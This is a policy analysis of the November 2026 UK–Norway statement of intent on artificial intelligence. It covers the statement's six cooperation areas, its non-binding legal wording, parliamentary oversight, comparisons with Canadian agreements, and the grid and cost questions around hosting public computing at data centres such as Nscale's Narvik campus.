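# The UK–Norway statement of intent on artificial intelligence of November 2026

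## What was signed in Oslo, and what led to it

The UK–Norway statement of intent on artificial intelligence is a short text naming six areas where the two governments will explore working together on AI. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's Minister for AI, and Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's Minister of Digitalisation and Public Governance, signed it in Oslo on 12 November 2026, in two copies, both in English. The UK government published the full text as *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A statement of intent sets out what governments plan to do without legally binding them to do it. According to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026), the Norwegian government said the two sides aim to follow up with a memorandum of understanding, a usually non-binding document that would specify who does what.

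The ministers met on the margins of the Atlantic Future Forum, a British-led, invitation-only summit for defence, security and technology leaders that began in 2018. The Royal Navy hosts it aboard one of its two aircraft carriers. The forum described the Oslo meeting, held aboard HMS Prince of Wales, as its first in mainland Europe. The ship had come almost directly from exercises in and around Norway. According to the Royal Navy's *UK flagship arrives in Oslo for UK-led international talks on security* (2026), the ship's jets had joined Norwegian jets to escort an American bomber, and the ship had loaded ammunition near Namsos, the first time a carrier of its class had done so in a foreign port. NATO (2026) reported that its Secretary General, Mark Rutte, spoke on board on 11 November. The next day, within hours of the AI signing, the British Defence Secretary told the same audience that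 the UK has no closer partner in protecting its waters than Norway (Streeting, 2026, *Defence Secretary Wes Streeting speech at Atlantic Future Forum*).

AI was a side matter at the forum. The two host governments closed the event with a summary of what representatives from 30 countries had discussed, the UK government's *Atlantic Future Forum 2026 Co-Hosts Statement* (2026). It covers Russia, Ukraine, national resilience and arms production, and has a line on bringing new technology into military use faster, but it does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". This omission is weak evidence, since a summary of a 30-country meeting would not be expected to mention a deal between two of its hosts' ministers. However, it does mention a naval framework that the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of northern European militaries, had agreed on 10 November. The forum gave Narayan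 and Micaelsen an occasion to meet, and the other countries present made no commitments under the AI statement.

### The six areas and the bodies involved

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. Training builds a model, and the model then runs every time somebody uses it, so a country needs compute even if it never builds a model of its own. Frontier AI, which the ministers called "advanced AI", means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. As models improve, a frontier model in spring can be an ordinary one by winter. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves, including what harm it could cause. For instance, testers might put a model in a simulated company network and record how far it gets in breaking into the other machines.

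The ministers agreed to explore cooperation in the following areas.

1. On compute, the two countries will look at secure commercial hosting for national computing equipment and for public workloads (computing done for a public body, such as running a health service's records), and at trying out and selling new AI hardware from either country.
2. On defence, a British taskforce and a Norwegian military centre will look for AI-enabled capabilities that the two countries could develop, test and use together.
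3. On testing, the UK's AI Security Institute and AI Norway will share good practice in AI security and evaluation, and exchange what they know about the capabilities and risks of frontier AI.
4. On international rules, the governments will talk more about making AI governance compatible across borders, and about backing each other's initiatives in international forums and standards work.
5. On research and industry, they will compare policies that support AI research and put researchers, funding agencies and businesses in touch.
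6. On converging technologies, they will exchange views on what follows as AI combines with quantum technologies, biotechnology and robotics.

Eight public bodies appear in the text by name.

| Body | Country | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Taskforce RAID | UK | The British partner for work on AI-enabled defence capabilities |
| Defence Centre for Data and AI | Norway | The Norwegian partner for the same work |
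| AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK | The government body that tests frontier AI models |
| AI Norway (KI Norge) | Norway | A national hub for responsible AI use within the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | UK | The national authority on cyber security |
| National Security Authority (NSM) | Norway | The authority for preventive security, including cyber security |
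| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) | UK | The ministry that coordinates the work on the British side |
| Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance | Norway | The ministry that coordinates the work on the Norwegian side |

Narayan and Micaelsen paired working-level bodies only for defence and testing. Compute is first on their list of six areas, but so far only the two coordinating ministries, which cover all six, are responsible for it.

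### The agreements behind it

The ministers presented their statement as a complement to four existing arrangements: the Norwegian-UK Strategic Partnership, the Green Industrial Partnership, the Security Dialogue and the Lunna House Agreement, which is a defence pact.

The Strategic Partnership came first, and the AI statement draws on it most. Prime Ministers Jonas Gahr Støre and Keir Starmer signed it on 16 December 2024 in Øygarden, outside Bergen, at a plant that receives carbon dioxide for storage under the seabed. The Norwegian government's text, *Joint Declaration on the Norwegian-UK Strategic Partnership*, is about two pages long and mostly concerns defence and energy. The two leaders promised closer military cooperation "across all domains", joint development of military capabilities, protection of pipelines and cables in the North Sea, and shared work against sabotage, espionage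 and disinformation. They also promised to cooperate on clean energy and carbon storage, do further work on trade, and, in a single sentence, collaborate on skills and education.

Neither AI nor computing comes up. The nearest things to it are a reference to "malicious cyber activities" and the sentence on skills. So when Narayan and Micaelsen called AI "a new area of bilateral cooperation", they were right about the record between the two governments. (Universities had got there earlier. The Research Council of Norway lists University College London and Cambridge among the partners in a research project under Arnoldo Frigessi at the University of Oslo.)

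The gain from calling AI a new area of the partnership is mostly administrative, because the 2024 declaration already allowed for work on it. In that declaration, Støre and Starmer committed their governments to more dialogue on the listed subjects "and other topics", and to annual meetings of officials and ministers that would review the scope of the partnership. The two governments could have taken up AI at one of those meetings without signing anything. But before November, an official in Oslo who wanted to work with London on testing AI models would have had to present it as cyber security, or perhaps as defence. There is now a text on AI itself, signed by a minister from each side, and a ministry in each capital is responsible for progress. Narayan and Micaelsen also tied AI to the partnership's existing aims of security, resilience, sustainable growth and innovation, which gives officials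 who do not deal with technology a reason to pay attention to the work.

A better reason to take the link seriously is that the 2024 declaration led to practical cooperation. The same day, Støre's office announced three steps in the Norwegian government's *Strengthening Norway's strategic cooperation with the UK* (2024): a green industrial partnership in 2025, a renewed defence cooperation agreement, and Norwegian participation in the British Carrier Strike Group. The Norwegian government's *Joint Statement on Enhanced Defence Cooperation between Norway and the United Kingdom* (2025), published two months later, builds explicitly on the declaration. In the weeks before the Oslo forum, a Norwegian frigate was escorting HMS Prince of Wales.

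The Green Industrial Partnership is the closest precedent for what Norway now wants on AI. The prime ministers announced it in December 2024, before the details had been worked out, and the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 7 May 2025. The Norwegian government's *Norway and the United Kingdom to strengthen cooperation on clean industry* (2025) lists the partnership's aims as green industry, energy security, reliable supplies of raw materials, and more trade and investment in low-emission sectors. The partnership also covers carbon capture and storage. It is relevant to AI because data centres use a great deal of electricity, and both governments want that electricity to be clean.

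At the same pace, an AI memorandum would arrive in early April 2027. That is probably optimistic, because British and Norwegian energy officials already had an annual dialogue and a long history of joint work before they wrote theirs, and AI officials have neither. But the comparison is a rough guide, and a memorandum that had not appeared by the end of 2027 would be slow by the two countries' standard.

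The Security Dialogue is the most obscure of the four. Its most likely origin is the December 2024 announcement, in which Støre said the two countries were "establishing regular contact on both trade policy and national security". If so, it is a standing channel between security officials and a natural place to discuss anything about frontier AI that the two sides would want to keep private.

### What each country brings

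Narayan and Micaelsen wrote of "complementary strengths" in AI, research and innovation, secure digital infrastructure and clean energy, but did not say which country has which. The obvious reading is that Britain supplies most of the AI and research, Norway supplies most of the clean energy, and each would like to offer the other secure infrastructure. The available figures are rough but fit this reading.

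Britain has a large public research budget. Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle* reports that Vallance, the former science minister, secured a public research and development budget of £86 billion for the years 2026 to 2030. The main funding agency, UK Research and Innovation, gets £38.6 billion of it. The money covers every field from medicine to astronomy, so the figures show the size of the system Norwegian researchers might join but not how much goes to AI. Britain's more specific asset is AISI, which has experience of testing frontier models that few governments can match.

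Norway's AI effort is smaller and newer. The Norwegian government's *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*, a speech to Japanese companies, lists six AI research centres, a first national language model on the way, and a supercomputer called Olivia with 17 times the country's previous compute capacity. That last figure measures Norway's growth and doesn't compare it with other countries. The speaker also said that the biggest barrier to AI in Norway is a lack of competence, ahead of technology and regulation, and that AI Norway exists to lower it.

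If that diagnosis is right, British know-how would do more for Norway than British machines. Norway, for its part, offers power. It generates nearly all of its electricity from hydropower and wind, so it can give data centre operators a large, clean and steady supply, which is hard to find in most of Europe. Britain has been trying to build data centres at home too. The UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* lists data infrastructure and AI Growth Zones, the areas where the government wants to speed up data centre construction, among Narayan's duties. So the two countries are partners in compute and, to some degree, rivals for the same investment.

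### New ministers and a busy September

Both signatories were new to their posts. Narayan became Minister for AI on 20 July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister. He was the first minister responsible for AI to attend cabinet, according to Stanciuc's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026). Before his appointment, he was a junior minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Burnham abolished.

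The reorganisation split responsibility for AI between two departments. According to the UK government's July fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister. Vallance chairs a new AI Taskforce, also at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. BIST took on research and innovation, and Narayan's duties there also include AI policy and the national AI research computers.

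Yet BIST coordinates the work with Norway. It has most of the powers over compute and research, but it does not run AISI, on which the testing work depends, and the defence work will need the Ministry of Defence. Narayan holds his post jointly in BIST and the Cabinet Office, which should help while he remains in it, but arrangements that depend on one person's joint appointment tend to fare badly in a reshuffle.

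Norway's set-up is simpler because Micaelsen's ministry deals with both AI and digital policy. The ministry announced AI Norway in March 2025 as part of its preparations for the EU's AI Act (Norwegian government, *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*, 2025). Micaelsen took over from Karianne Tung on 11 September 2026, two months before the signing. In an early interview, he said that digital security was a very important part of his agenda, that he saw room for more security cooperation with the Nordic countries and the rest of Europe, and that he wanted Norway to have access to AI that can protect it against AI (Resvoll, *Digitaliseringsministeren etterspør KI som beskytter mot KI*, 2026). The following week, he and Støre signed an agreement with unions and employers on the safe use of AI at work (Skipperø, *Ny avtale om KI på jobb*, 2026).

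The two prime ministers took up AI over the same few weeks. Burnham and Støre spoke on 23 July, three days after Narayan's appointment. The UK government's account of the conversation, *PM meeting with Prime Minister Støre of Norway* (2026), covers Ukraine, NATO, a frigate deal and Erling Haaland's goals at the World Cup, but does not mention AI. The UN General Assembly followed. On 21 September Støre and Finland's president launched the Call for Control, an appeal for stronger control of frontier AI (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, 2026). The next day Burnham told the Assembly that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" for global AI principles and standards, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*.

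Burnham and Støre discussed AI when they met in Liverpool on 27 September. Downing Street's account of that meeting, *PM meeting with Prime Minister Støre of Norway* (UK government, 2026), says they talked about the international cooperation needed for "rapidly developing technology", and that Burnham promised to continue the discussion about AI through Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. The account does not mention a bilateral agreement, but such accounts are short and selective, so officials may well have been drafting one by then. Narayan and Micaelsen signed the statement of intent six and a half weeks later.

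The September diplomacy probably settled the statement's timing rather than producing it, since both countries were already signing agreements of this kind. In March, under Tung, Norway had signed a joint statement with Canada on AI and digital sovereignty, a state's ability to keep control of the digital services it depends on (Norwegian government, *Norway collaborating with Canada on digital sovereignty and AI*, 2026). Britain agreed a memorandum with Australia in May (UK government, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*), and in August it published a declaration of intent on an AI partnership with Ukraine (UK government, *Joint Declaration of Intent*, 2026). Britain and Australia went straight to a memorandum centred on a partnership between their AI institutes, while Britain and Norway chose a much wider list of subjects and left the memorandum for later.

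## What the text commits the two governments to

Narayan and Micaelsen "committed to explore collaboration in the following potential areas", and this wording applies to all six areas listed below it. Some items open with stronger verbs, such as "accelerating" for compute and "establishing" for defence, but the two governments have agreed only to explore doing these things. The commitment on new AI hardware is weaker still, because the ministers agreed to explore "exploring possibilities".

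The few firmer promises come after the list, where "explore" no longer applies. Both ministers agreed to remain in regular contact, and they gave one ministry in each country the job of coordinating the work. Both governments would have kept their word even if officials looked at all six areas, found nothing worth doing and told their ministers so.

The statement is most specific about testing. The text published by the UK government names four bodies for this work and mainly commits them to sharing what they know, which officials could start doing almost immediately without new funding. For defence, it names a body on each side, but their task is to "identify opportunities", which a list of ideas would satisfy. Compute is the most tangible subject, but the text assigns no working-level body to it.

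In the other three areas, the governments commit mostly to discussion. The ministers named none of the funding agencies and businesses that they want to connect, and a single seminar would fulfil the commitment to exchange views on converging technologies.

### Why the governments are "Participants"

In the short legal paragraph that ends the statement, the ministers declared that the text "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". This means that neither government can take the other to an international tribunal for failing to cooperate. A data centre company, for example, also cannot go to court in London or Oslo to demand the hosting contract that the ministers seemed to have in mind.

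Cooperation is also subject to each side's laws, policies and "available resources". "Available resources" means that the statement provides no new money, so whoever does the work must pay for it from an existing budget or ask for a bigger one. "Policies" is a wider exception, since a government can change its policies at any time. The statement also leaves all other international agreements unchanged. This matters more for Norway, which applies much of the EU's single-market law through the European Economic Area agreement and could not promise Britain anything that conflicts with it.

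In this paragraph the two governments are "Participants", a word British treaty lawyers choose deliberately. Hill (2024), in *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, a presentation by a treaty lawyer and consultant to the British Foreign Office, pairs treaty terms with their non-binding equivalents: "parties" become "participants", "shall" becomes "will", and "obligations" become "commitments". The last pair matters because the main sentence of the Oslo text uses "committed", which is a strong word in ordinary English but suggests a promise without legal force to a British treaty drafter. One of Hill's sample disclaimers has the same wording as the one in the statement. The ministers used a treaty term once, when they "agreed" to remain in regular contact, but it has no legal effect because of the express disclaimer further down.

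Norwegian officials reach the same conclusion by different reasoning. In Norway's *Reply to the questionnaire on "the practice of States and international organisations"* (2024), written for the Council of Europe, they explained that Norway keeps the word "agreement" for binding texts but judges every document by its content, whatever its title. A clause denying any legal obligation is usually enough to make a document non-binding. The same test applies to the planned memorandum of understanding. Norway uses that title for both binding and non-binding texts, whereas Britain uses it for non-binding ones, so the memorandum will almost certainly be non-binding too.

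The Norwegian reply is also weak evidence that the statement had backing from more than one ministry in Oslo. Norwegian ministries can conclude non-binding documents in their own field, generally without consulting the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. But Micaelsen signed for the Government of the Kingdom of Norway, and documents in the whole government's name should normally go through the Foreign Ministry, because no other ministry represents the government as a whole. If officials followed that rule, the Foreign Ministry reviewed the text and did not block it.

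### What the two parliaments can do

Neither parliament had to approve the statement or be told about it. The British government must normally lay a treaty before both Houses for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the Commons can delay ratification by voting against the treaty. These rules do not apply to non-binding texts. According to UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*, the government does not have to notify Parliament of such texts, and the Commons has no established route for debating them.

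Baroness Chapman confirmed to the Lords this April that the government treats such texts like other expressions of its policy, and that it may need to bring them to Parliament's attention where they raise questions of public importance (Parallel Parliament's *Treaties*, 2026). In May, Seema Malhotra, a Foreign Office minister, declined to list those signed since July 2024. Any department can negotiate one, and the Foreign Office keeps no central list, according to a second answer in Parallel Parliament's *Treaties* (2026). By contrast, the Foreign Secretary is responsible for treaties even when another department negotiates them, according to the UK government's *UK Treaties*.

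The Storting, Norway's parliament, hears about non-binding documents only if they are particularly significant, and only when it receives the government's records for the past year. Norway keeps no register of these documents and rarely publishes them.

So the memorandum could come into effect without much notice. Ministers would probably announce it, but Baroness Chapman has said that such texts sometimes have to stay confidential. She gave defence as an example, and defence is one of the six areas. Members of both parliaments can still question ministers, and they get a real say once the cooperation needs new money or a change in the law.

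Some peers think this is too little. In a March debate transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026), Lord Goldsmith, the outgoing chair of the Lords committee on international agreements, complained that a text's form, rather than its importance, decides whether Parliament examines it. His committee had already noted a trend towards non-binding texts on politically significant matters, according to Wired-Gov's *Treaty scrutiny in Westminster*. The complaint has little force against the Oslo statement, which contains almost nothing to examine, but it would have more against a memorandum under which one country's health records were stored in the other's data centres.

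### From the statement to working cooperation

The next step is the memorandum that Norway's government announced, according to Xinhua. The signed text does not mention the memorandum, so it does not commit Britain to one.

A memorandum usually adds formal arrangements for carrying out the work. BritishAmerican Business' *Creating a Rationale* found that all of Britain's memoranda with American states, except the one with Washington State, set up a working group, in most cases to meet every six months. By March 2024 every group had met at least once, except those for Texas and Florida, whose texts were still new. A memorandum can also list activities. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding on cooperation in the field of conflict resolution*, for example, includes plans for Britain and Qatar to share analysis and organise events. A memorandum can also set out how the arrangement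 ends, often on six months' written notice in Hill's examples. The Oslo statement has no end date or exit clause, and hardly needs them because either side can simply stop.

The table sets out the steps that normally lie between a signed statement and officials doing useful work together.

| Step | Position in the signed text |
|---|---|
| Coordinating ministries | Named: BIST for Britain, the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance for Norway |
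| Bodies to do the work | Named for testing and defence only |
| Memorandum of understanding | Absent; Norway's government has announced the aim |
| Lead officials | None named |
| Money | None; the work depends on "available resources" |
| Work plan | None, and no deadline for writing one |
| Published results | No duty to report to anybody or to publish anything |

The missing deadline is probably the most important gap. Money can come later, and an exchange of testing methods costs little, but officials can easily put off work that has no date. A non-binding text can include a deadline. Hill quotes a non-binding memorandum whose participants intended to meet within sixty days to develop an action plan with timetables. On that schedule, British and Norwegian officials would meet by 11 January 2027. A non-binding text can also name a specific output. IET's *US and UK sign landmark agreement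 to improve safety of AI* reports that the American and British AI safety institutes said they intended to carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. Narayan and Micaelsen could have included a date or an output without taking on any legal risk.

### What happened after similar texts with Canada

Canada has signed up to AI cooperation with both countries this year, so it offers two comparisons.

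The Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) contains the key sentence of the British text word for word, including "committed to explore" and "potential areas", and nearly the same promise of regular contact. Officials seem to have used the Canadian text as a template in the autumn. It had followed a February meeting at an AI summit in India between Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, and Karianne Tung, Micaelsen's predecessor. It was issued on 14 March, when Prime Minister Mark Carney was in Oslo on what the Norwegian government's *Norway and Canada agree on strategic cooperation* (2026) described as the first official visit by a Canadian prime minister in 46 years.

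The UK–Norway statement improves on Solomon and Tung's text, which listed five areas without naming any agency to work on them, put no ministry in charge of coordination and included no legal paragraph. Solomon and Tung's text did include one concrete possibility that the UK–Norway statement lacks, which is that Norway would explore joining the Sovereign Technology Alliance. Canada and Germany founded the alliance to reduce their reliance on outside technology providers, and the Norwegian government confirmed that it was considering joining.

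The first follow-up was another statement ten days later, in which the two countries' research ministers reaffirmed their commitment to cooperate on subjects including AI and quantum technologies, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Research Cooperation* (2026).

Carney and Støre reviewed progress in Ottawa on 20 September and issued a statement, which Elicksen (2026) reprinted in *Joint statement by Prime Minister Carney and Prime Minister of Norway*. The two space agencies had finalised a memorandum that the leaders had announced in March. A Canadian state trading company and Norway's defence procurement agency had finalised a partnership, also announced in March, to buy military equipment for Ukraine. The coast guards had signed an agreement in June and had already trained together in Arctic waters. On technology, the leaders' opening summary claims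 only deeper collaboration in "emerging technologies", a term that could cover a very wide range of work.

In each of the successful cases, two specific agencies had a specific document to finish, and they finished it within about six months. The AI text of March gave nobody such a task. The Oslo statement names agencies for testing and defence, and if Norway gets its memorandum, there will also be a document to finish. Those two areas therefore start from a better position than anything in the Canadian text. Compute and the three areas of dialogue start from roughly the same position as the areas in the Canadian text.

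Britain's older partnership with Canada covers only AI security. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published a month before the Oslo signing, includes common standards, information-sharing, and technical cooperation between the two countries' AI institutes. Most of its promises are worded "we will", but staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations are only to be explored, and the announcement has no budget or deadline either.

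The partnership dates from May 2024. Almost two and a half years later, the two governments still listed "establishing regular exchanges" on frontier AI as a task, so the earlier exchanges were probably irregular or limited in scope. That is slow for two close allies that each have an institute. But the partnership outlasted two British prime ministers and one Canadian prime minister, and both sides wanted more of it, so their staff probably found it at least somewhat useful.

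Canada also has the advantage of belonging to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group that includes Britain, the United States, Australia and New Zealand but not Norway. Britain and Canada intend to pass sensitive reports through it. Some of the most useful knowledge about a frontier model, such as exactly how testers got it to break into a network, is too dangerous to circulate freely, so AISI and AI Norway would have to agree on another channel before they could share it.

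### Is the statement mostly symbolic?

There is a good case that the text commits the two governments to little. Norwegian officials themselves warned in their 2024 reply that non-binding documents can be vague, create unrealistic expectations and lack accountability, and the Oslo text fits that description. Its central sentence is second-hand, and the published version still has square brackets around the date of signing, as a draft would. An earlier British agreement also used the word "explore". The UK government's *Dual agreements cement UK-Canada science and innovation ties* records that, under Rishi Sunak, Britain and Canada agreed to explore working together on compute and a shared resource for AI research. When Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership this October, they listed the earlier agreements it built on, and the compute agreement was not among them. This is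 weak evidence that nothing came of it, since the renewal was about security. Worse, a signed text can take the place of work, because a minister can point to it when asked what the government is doing.

The reply to this objection is that officials need a contact and permission to work together more than they need an enforceable promise. Suppose an engineer at AI Norway wants to know how AISI tests whether a model can hack. The engineer has to find the right person in London, and that person needs a reason to spend an afternoon on a small country's questions when the next American model is about to come out. The statement helps with both, even though no court would enforce it. In the Lords debate, a former minister called non-binding texts "very useful tools for engagement".

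The same peer then asked how many such texts there were and what effect they had had. Without a central list, the Foreign Office cannot easily answer. So nobody knows what share of them have had any effect, and the known successes come largely from governments' own progress reports, which are unlikely to record failures.

The British and Norwegian governments have a decent record with each other. Besides the green industry memorandum, their defence ministers signed the Lunna House Agreement, on joint naval operations and equipment, on 4 December 2025 (Shephard Media's *New UK-Norway pact covers warship, missile and autonomous system collaboration* (2025)), twelve days before the Strategic Partnership's first anniversary. But the reasons for that pact included frigates and growing Russian activity in the North Atlantic, and the two navies would have wanted it anyway. AI testing has some of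 the same urgency, now that models can break into well-defended networks, but an exchange of views on robotics does not.

The objection seems right about the three areas of dialogue but too harsh about testing and defence, where the statement gives particular people a reason to start. Compute is harder to judge because permission is worth little there without funding.

### A yardstick for delivery

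The four-level scale below is this report's own, and neither government has adopted it. Each level is harder to reach than the one before.

1. Contact: the bodies concerned have named leads who meet. The ministers have already promised regular contact between themselves, so this earns little credit.
2. Exchange of information: one side learns something that it could not have read on a website, such as an unpublished test method. Outsiders will rarely see this happen, but a secondment or a regular briefing would be a good sign.
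3. Joint output: the two sides make something together, for instance a set of test results, a proposal to a standards body or a shared call for research projects.
4. Spending or changed practice: a budget contains money for the work, or a public body buys, tests or uses AI differently because of it.

A signed memorandum does not count towards any of these, since it is only a more detailed promise. The Canadian and Norwegian coast guards reached joint output by holding shared exercises within about three months of signing their memorandum. AI officials have less practice at working together, so a first joint output on testing by the end of 2027 would be a respectable pace. For compute, only spending or changed practice should count, because two ministries can exchange information about data centres for years without hosting anything. Defence is the hardest area to judge from outside. Work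 there could reach the top level in secret, so a long silence would be weaker evidence of failure than it would be for testing.

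## Hosting public computing in each other's data centres

In the first area on their list, the ministers aim for "secure and resilient commercial hosting of national compute assets and public workloads". Hosting means supplying the building, power, cooling and network connection for someone else's computing, and "commercial" means a company does it for a fee. "National compute assets" most naturally means machines that a state has paid for, such as Britain's AI research computers or Norway's Olivia. Public workloads could run on those machines or on rented ones.

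Narayan and Micaelsen did not say whose computing would move, in which direction, or who would pay. Their words fit at least four arrangements.

1. Britain buys chips, puts them in a Norwegian data centre, and pays the rent and the electricity bill.
2. British public bodies rent time on machines that a company owns in Norway.
3. Norwegian public bodies put machines, or backup copies of important records, in Britain.
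4. Nothing crosses the border. Each government uses commercial data centres at home, some of them run by companies from the other country, and officials agree on shared security requirements.

The first two make the most economic sense, because power is cheaper in Norway. The third would appeal mainly as insurance. Teige (2026), in *Norway and Britain's AI Pact*, takes the clause to mean secure hosting for public-sector computing, and says it raises a practical question about where public services run powerful AI systems. But the fourth may be the most likely, since it avoids arguments about which country holds the other's data. The ministers also tied the cooperation to their industrial policy ambitions, and a Norwegian agency that rented computing from a British company in Norway would serve those ambitions without sending any data abroad.

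The statement does not let a ministry award a contract to a favoured company without competition. Both countries belong to the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement and have their own rules on open competition, so a host would usually have to compete for the contract unless the buyer could rely on a security exemption.

### Scarce grid connections in both countries

Britain's reason to host public computing abroad is its electricity grid. In 2025 the government set out to expand the AI Research Resource, the publicly funded supercomputers that British researchers use for AI, twentyfold by 2030. Machines on that scale need sites with a lot of power, which are hard to find. Nscale, a London company that builds data centres and rents out the chips inside them, planned its first British data centre at Loughton in Essex. Microsoft, the intended main tenant, has withdrawn, according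 to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*. Røise (2026), in *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale*, reports that the withdrawal followed several delays. Jones (2026), in *Microsoft Drops Nscale AI Data Center After UK Power Delays*, writing for a cryptocurrency news site, attributes the withdrawal to grid delays that had pushed reliable power into the 2030s. This is only one site, but a public supercomputer with the same wait would miss the 2030 target.

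Norway has cheaper electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and company disclosures, puts the cost at 4 to 5 cents per unit (presumably a kilowatt-hour) for a large site near Narvik, compared with up to 10 cents in other parts of Europe. But Norway has a queue for grid connections too. *Dropper flere datasenterplaner i Norge* (Sævold, 2026) reported on 12 November, the day of the signing, that the Icelandic operator atNorth had given up its reserved power for projects in Indre Østfold and Sør-Odal because the wait was too long. According to *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026), Nscale wants up to one gigawatt for a site at Hemnes in the north, but the queue is already full and Nscale would get the power only if somebody else dropped out.

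*Nordic countries are rethinking how data centres get power* (Pedersen, 2026) describes two Norwegian proposals for a pause. The Socialist Left Party wants a temporary halt to building new data centres until national rules exist, modelled on a five-year restriction on shopping centres that began in 1999. Tekna, an association of technology and science professionals, wants an end to reserving grid capacity for new data centres. Its president, Elisabet Haugsbø, argues that Norway could commit its spare capacity before the government presents its long-term policy, which should come towards the end of 2027. Neither pause is national policy. Figures from Statnett, the grid operator, suggest that data centres could take the equivalent of 60% of Norway's electricity surplus if companies built every project in the queue. Some projects will not be built, as atNorth has just shown, so 60% is closer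 to an upper limit than a forecast.

The objection remains serious for the Oslo statement because Norwegian factories and towns want the same capacity. Tekna would replace first come, first served with a judgement of each project's wider public value, and the Socialist Left would exempt data centres that perform essential functions. Public computing might do well under either rule, but it is unclear whether a British health service would count as essential in Norway. A Norwegian MP would find it hard to tell a local manufacturer that it does unless Norway got something in return, such as a share of the computing for its own researchers. The memorandum would also come before the national policy if it moved at the pace of the green industry partnership, so British officials could agree to hosting arrangements without knowing who will get power.

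### The campus near Narvik

The obvious candidate to host is the campus that Nscale is building at Kvandal, near Narvik in northern Norway. It began as Stargate Norway, a project of Nscale, OpenAI and the Norwegian investment company Aker. According to Data Center Map's *Stargate Norway*, the original plan was to install 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, by the end of 2026, with 230 MW of capacity at first and perhaps 520 MW later.

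The partners will almost certainly miss that date. Epoch AI lists the site as under construction with no computing power yet, based on its most recent satellite image, from 5 July, and projects 92 MW for the chips. According to Fenstad's *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (2026), the contractor Hent has signed a contract for three buildings with a combined capacity of 100 MW and plans to finish them in 2027. The two capacity figures are roughly consistent, since cooling and other equipment use part of a building's power.

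The rest of the 230 MW is less certain. In May, Nscale (2026) announced $790 million in committed loans for the campus from a group of lenders that includes Eksfin, the Norwegian state's export finance agency. A second $790 million, for a further 115 MW, was uncommitted, so funding for about half of the campus was probably still not guaranteed.

The customer at Narvik is probably Microsoft. Nscale (2026) announced in April that it was expanding an agreement with Microsoft, with more than 30,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs to follow at Narvik in 2027, and Epoch AI also lists Microsoft as the likely user. Fenstad named OpenAI in September, but the company's own announcement is better evidence. Nscale has not announced any space for a public body, so a British ministry that wanted computing at Narvik soon would probably have to buy it from Microsoft.

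Nscale's other Norwegian sites are either late or waiting for power.

| Site | Plan | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kvandal, near Narvik | 230 MW, mainly for Microsoft | Three buildings (100 MW) under contract, due in 2027 |
| Glomfjord | Data centre for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company | Six months behind schedule |
| Ballangsleira, also in Narvik municipality | 140 MW | In the grid queue |
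| Hemnes, Helgeland | Up to 1 GW | In the grid queue |

EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* attributes the Glomfjord delay to leaks in the cooling system, local regulations and slow construction. In September, the energy regulator NVE warned Nscale that it could face fines over its Narvik site. In NVE's view, the company had started building there without submitting a required analysis of how others could use the site's surplus heat (Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026)). This is a minor issue for a project of this size, but a government looking for a careful host would notice it.

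Nscale's finances matter more. Dina (2026) reports in *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* that the company's debt rose from $78.9 million at the end of 2025 to $5.5 billion on 30 September, and that it lost $1.69 billion in nine months on revenue of $307.5 million. Only $6.4 billion of its $105.8 billion in customer contracts was active. Heavy losses are normal while a data centre company builds, because it pays for chips long before customers rent them. But Nscale has told American regulators that it will need more capital, and a public body might want a host that will still be operating in ten years.

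### What 50 MW in Norway would save

A 50 MW facility, half the size of the three Narvik buildings, would use 438,000 MWh a year at full load, so each £10/MWh difference in price is worth £4.38 million a year. The widest price gap that Epoch AI's figures clearly support is 5 cents a unit. If that means US cents per kilowatt-hour, the saving would be about $22 million a year.

This is small compared with the price of the equipment. Epoch AI projects a cost of $3.5 billion for Narvik's 92 MW, so 50 MW at the same rate would cost about $1.9 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, that is $380 million a year, and even the $22 million saving is less than 6% of that. Each month the chips sat idle waiting for a grid connection would waste about $32 million of their value. So a public body choosing between Essex and Narvik should care much more about when it will get power than about the price.

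Distance adds delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a signal takes 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 km and back. A round trip between London and Narvik would take longer, because they are slightly more than 2,000 km apart, cables do not run straight, and network equipment adds delay. Someone waiting several seconds for an AI system to write a reply would not notice, but software often makes many requests one after another. If a benefits office in London had to look up 100 records in turn in a database in Narvik, the clerk would wait at least two seconds longer for each case.

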